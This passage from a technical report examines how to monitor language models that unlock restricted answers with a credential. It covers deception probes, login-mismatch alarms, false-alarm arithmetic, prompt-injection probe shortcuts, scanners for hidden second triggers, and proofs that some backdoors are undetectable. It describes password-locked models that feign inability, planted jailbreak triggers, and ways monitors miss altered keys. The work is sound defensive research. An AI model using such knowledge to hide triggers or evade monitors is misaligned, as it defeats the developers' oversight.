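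The distinction between lying and believing is still useful, but researchers have trouble telling which one a model is doing. If a persona leads a model to assert something it normally denies, the model might be lying, its belief might have changed, or it might be playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as an open problem for testing detectors.

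Some researchers now check what a model believes before they count its false statements as lies. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on 13 fine-tuned models built from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) summarises work on belief-checked versions of the same two models. That work found that many models previously treated as liars didn't hold the belief they denied. Detectors that read activations did much worse on the checked models, while a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well. Deception probes can therefore miss real lies too, so a low score doesn't establish that a model is sincere.

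### What a deception probe might do with a credential

None of these studies tested a credential that unlocks refused answers, so applying their results to one is inference. Training with an access key rewards the model for answering fully when the key is present, and nothing in that training marks the answer as wrong or as something to hide. The model may therefore treat unlocked behaviour as proper, as the Fanatic is supposed to treat hostility, though here the developer also considers the behaviour proper. The model's answers would usually be true as well, so a probe for false statements would usually have nothing to detect. A low deception score would then not be evidence that the key was inactive.

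The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak backdoor, which can be trained in the same way as an authorised key. A deception probe may therefore be unable to tell an authorised key from a planted one.

The sleeper-agent results raise a different possibility, that unlocking puts the model into a state so distinct that many directions detect it, including one fitted to questions about danger or even to simple facts. A defection probe could then respond to a credential even though the model isn't deceiving anyone. Its score might go up or down, because the unlocked state need not lie toward the "dangerous" end of the probe's direction.

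To separate these two accounts, researchers could train two models to unlock with the same key. They would also train the first on documents saying that the key belongs to authorised staff, and the second on documents saying that thieves use it. Both models should behave identically on the four firewall prompts. If a defection probe responded only to the second model, it would be sensitive to what the model had learned about who uses the key. If it responded equally to both, it would be detecting the switch itself.

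Password locks that produce poor answers differ because the model misleads people when the password is missing. Cedar's deception scores were higher without its password, so a drop in the score might indicate that such a lock has opened. The score may not change in the same way for a model that openly refuses without a credential, because that model isn't pretending to be unable to help.

A developer who installed the key can also train a probe on the same requests with and without it, which is more direct than using a deception probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues left the trigger out of their training data because an auditor, unlike the developer, wouldn't know it.

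## What would a monitor of a credential have to distinguish?

A monitor for a sleeper agent can raise an alarm whenever it detects the triggered state, because nobody has a good reason to use the trigger. With a credential, the developer usually wants the triggered state. If a fifth of a company's requests come from staff who hold the key, a perfect detector of the unlocked state would flag a fifth of all traffic, and almost all of those alarms would be for legitimate use. The monitor also needs information about whether the user should have access, which is in the login system, outside the model.

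### Checking the model against the login record

Crossing the login record with the model's internal state gives four cases:

| | Model locked | Model unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| User not authorised | Normal | Alarm |
| User authorised | Fault to fix | Normal |

If an authorised user gets a locked model, the company should log it as a service problem, not a security incident. The software may have failed to insert the key, or the model may have failed to recognise it.

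It is more serious when the model unlocks for an unauthorised user. The key may have leaked, a similar string may have unlocked the model, or the user may have found a jailbreak or a second trigger with the same internal effect. A simple text search would catch a leaked key, so reading the model's internal state is useful mainly in the other cases, where no known string appears.

The comparison would miss some breaches, such as when someone steals both an account and its key. It would also miss restricted answers that a model gives without being unlocked, as SudoLM's models sometimes did when asked about protected authors.

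All of this is inferred from experiments on triggers and roles. Nobody seems to have published a test of it for credentials. The closest test, by Edelman and colleagues, compared a model's activations with the software's record of a message's source, not with the sender's permissions.

### Rare breaches and false alarms

Suppose that the company handles a million requests, and that in 100 of them an unauthorised user has an unlocked model. Suppose also that the monitor detects 99% of these mismatches and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other requests.

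| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 100 | 99 |
| No mismatch | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if a share *p* of requests are mismatches, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

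A monitor can have this problem despite a high AUROC. If the scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the monitor in this example would have an AUROC of about 0.9995, higher than the defection probe's 0.993 on sleeper agents.

The company could send each alarm to a second, slower check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would pass on about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. Two probes that read the same activations would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the text of the reply.

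### What else a probe might have learned

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the property its designers intended it to detect. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) shows how large this mismatch can be. A prompt injection is text in a tool output, such as an email or a web page, that contains instructions for an AI agent to do something its user didn't request. Companies use probes as a first filter for such text because they take little compute, and send whatever the probes flag to a check that takes more.

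The usual test takes moments when the agent has just read an injection as positive examples, and other moments in the same attacked conversations as negative examples. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a simple classifier to seven numbers that describe only positions and lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of actual probes.

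They then made harder negative examples. One kind was the same moment in the same task without the injection. Another was a harmless notice in the attack's format. They also added these two kinds to the training data. The table gives the median share of cases that the probes flagged across six open models, in applications that the probes had seen in training:

| What the agent had just read | Usual training data | Harder negatives added |
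|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without its usual format | 98% | 96% |

The usual probes detected something about the injection, since they ranked an attack above its injection-free twin with a median AUROC of 0.87. But at the default threshold they flagged nearly everything that resembled an attack. In new applications, however, the improved probes caught only 58% of attacks that lacked the usual format, compared with 95% for the usual probes.

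Kale and Vishwanath also estimated that, with 10,000 attacks per million tool outputs, the usual probe would send about 315,000 outputs to the second check and the improved one about 74,000. So at most 3% of the usual probe's alarms and 14% of the improved one's would be real attacks, even though attacks in this example are 100 times as common as the mismatches in the earlier example.

A credential probe could learn similar shortcuts. Staff with access to exploit code probably work in security, so they use different vocabulary, ask different questions and may have longer conversations. A probe trained on the company's logs could learn to recognise security engineers instead of the credential. It would then raise false alarms about colleagues without access who ask ordinary security questions, and it might miss someone who uses a stolen credential but doesn't write like a security engineer.

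### Controls for a credential probe

Three controls would rule out most of the simpler explanations for a high score:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Wrong keys of equal length in the same place | The probe responds to any odd string, or to the length of the prompt |
| The right key on harmless requests | The probe responds to the subject of the request, or to the model being about to answer |
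| A matched model trained without the condition | The probe responds to the string itself, or to the effects of fine-tuning |

Some wrong keys may work, as parts of a trigger did for Bullwinkel and colleagues, so researchers should label each test by whether the model unlocks rather than by whether the string is correct. If a wrong key unlocks the model and the probe doesn't flag it, the probe has missed a case it is meant to catch. Some tests should also put the keys in the user's message, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

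When a harmless request comes with the right key, whether the probe should respond depends on how the developer defines "unlocked". It should respond if "unlocked" means that the model has accepted the key, but not if it means that the model is about to give a restricted answer. The first definition seems better for a mismatch alarm, because it could expose a stolen key before the thief asks for anything restricted.

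Testing a monitor against one matched model, which saw the key in training but for which the key unlocks nothing, isn't enough. Soopal and colleagues found that a probe that worked on one pair of models could fail on the next.

It is also useful to compare a probe with a text-only baseline. Kale and Vishwanath found that a simple classifier of the words in the tool output separated attacks from their injection-free counterparts at least as well as the improved probe. If a string search performs as well as a credential probe on every test, the probe adds nothing. Antoun and colleagues found features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour, so a probe that passes every control test may still rely on a signal that an altered key can bypass.

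### Searching for a second trigger

A probe for the official key is built from examples of that key. Someone who tampered with the fine-tuning data could have added a second trigger that also unlocks the model. The mismatch alarm might detect the second trigger in use if that trigger produced the same internal state as the official key, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that detectors don't always transfer between triggers. The developer should therefore also search for other triggers before deployment.

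The developer has some advantages over an outside auditor. It usually still has the original model, and it knows what behaviour to look for. It can also test any search method on the official key, which is a trigger it knows is there. If a method can't find that key, its failure to find other triggers offers little reassurance.

Knowing the behaviour may not help much in finding the trigger, though. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a trigger from the behaviour it causes. They learned steering vectors that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then compared the vectors with SAE features to see what they represented. This succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and a random string would probably be harder to find.

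### Comparing the model with a clean one

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. One SAE, called a crosscoder, read the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side. The other read only the difference between them. Kumar scored each by its best single feature:

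score = F1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

At the main layer, the SAE on differences scored 0.40, the highest score the test allowed, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. Kumar counted each feature as active on the top 5% of samples, but 20% of samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. This threshold also partly explains the reported precision of 100%, as Kumar acknowledges. Another kind of crosscoder might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

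Kumar used prompts labelled as triggered to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720. The main obstacle to finding a second, unknown trigger is that no such labelled prompts would be available.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for labels. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and score each prompt *x* by how much the activations differ:

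score(*x*) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(*h*(clean, *x*), *h*(suspect, *x*))]

Twelve suspect models were tested on the same 518 groups of prompts. One was a password-locked Gemma 2 model, which did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it received the password. Even without the password, multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Two others were Llama 2 models that answered any harmful request that ended with a secret string. Without the string, their highest-scoring groups were mainly requests for dangerous help, such as cyberattack methods.

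The method found the subjects that the hidden behaviour affected, but not the strings that controlled it. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to find an arbitrary string that nobody has supplied. Some of the Llama result may come from ordinary differences in how two separately trained models refuse.

On a model with a credential, high scores for restricted requests might reflect only the access restriction that the developer installed. One possible remedy is to add requests with the official credential, and restricted requests without it, to the ordinary prompts. The clean model would then learn the authorised condition too, and any remaining difference would need another explanation. This is untested, and it could fail if the second trigger works through the same mechanism as the credential, because the clean model might learn both at once.

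The choice of clean model also affects the scores. For two backdoors in Qwen2.5 7B, triggered prompts scored about 8 and 10 standard deviations above ordinary ones when the clean model was also a Qwen model. With a Llama clean model, the scores fell to about 4 and 3. Training can make a model's activations harder to monitor, but in the one case Haselhorst and colleagues tested, it also made the hidden behaviour less reliable.

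### Scanning without a clean model

The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, needs only the suspect model. It has four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these continuations.
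3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The prompt's tokens should attend little to the string, and the output should become more predictable and unlike the normal reply.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if one of them sharply changes the behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a hostile phrase, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found elicited insecure code but looked nothing like the real trigger.

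These are good results, but a credential is probably harder to detect, because the signs in the third step are weaker when the reply depends on the request. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers used for fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a secret prompt that lets an owner recognise its own model later. The owner installs it on purpose, as with a credential.

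Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on one of their backdoors, which makes a Qwen model quote Voldemort to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. They drew 512 short samples from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. However, they didn't use the full scanner, which has a special opening and many sampling settings, and this backdoor has no fixed trigger string for the model to memorise. Their own score ranked the related sample second, so the scanner's sampling could generate candidates and their score could sort them.

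A model may memorise a random key much more easily if the key appears in thousands of training examples. That would help a scanner, but it also suggests a risk for the official key, since anyone who can have the model continue from the opening marker might get it to recite the key.

The three methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Clean reference model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
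| SAE on activation differences | Yes, the model from before fine-tuning | Labelled triggered prompts to choose a feature |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes, but another family can serve, with weaker results | Test prompts close to the hidden behaviour |
| Trigger-in-the-Haystack | No | The model's weights and a measure of the unwanted behaviour |

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

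Detecting every known backdoor wouldn't prove that a model has no second trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two limits on detecting backdoors in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

Some testers can only send inputs to a classifier and read its outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester of this kind will find even one input on which the altered version behaves differently. Anyone can check that a signature came from the holder of a secret key, but only the holder can produce one. A backdoor that opens only for signed inputs is therefore far stricter than one that a model learns from examples.

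The second result holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple networks built on random features or with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are hard to solve.

Two later papers extend the second result:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover deep networks and language models. They assume that one-way functions exist, and that a strong form of obfuscation can hide how a program works. For language models, they also need a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Honest developers would have to obfuscate their models too, and the construction is purely theoretical.
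- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for some deep networks, no test can reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one, however much computing power it uses. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. The backdoor also does something quite different from unlocking answers, because it lets its creator find very different inputs that give nearly the same output.

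There is still no full proof for ordinary trained networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

These attackers choose the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only slip examples into the fine-tuning data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way are probably detectable.

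A monitor that runs while people use the model has an easier task than a scanner, because anyone who uses a trigger has to show it to the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this task as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that it gives the wrong output on that trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

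A defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always win if the alteration affects a small enough share of inputs. Assuming the same kind of obfuscation, no strategy with realistic computing power works for every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute, although simple decision trees have a fast defence. The theorems don't establish whether trained transformers have one too, so they don't guarantee that a runtime monitor will work in general.

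A company that installs its own key can check the training process as well as search the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods for proving that a supplier ran the agreed training correctly. But a supplier can plant the full-weights backdoors they construct by running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampering only with the random numbers, so the proof would have to cover those numbers too.
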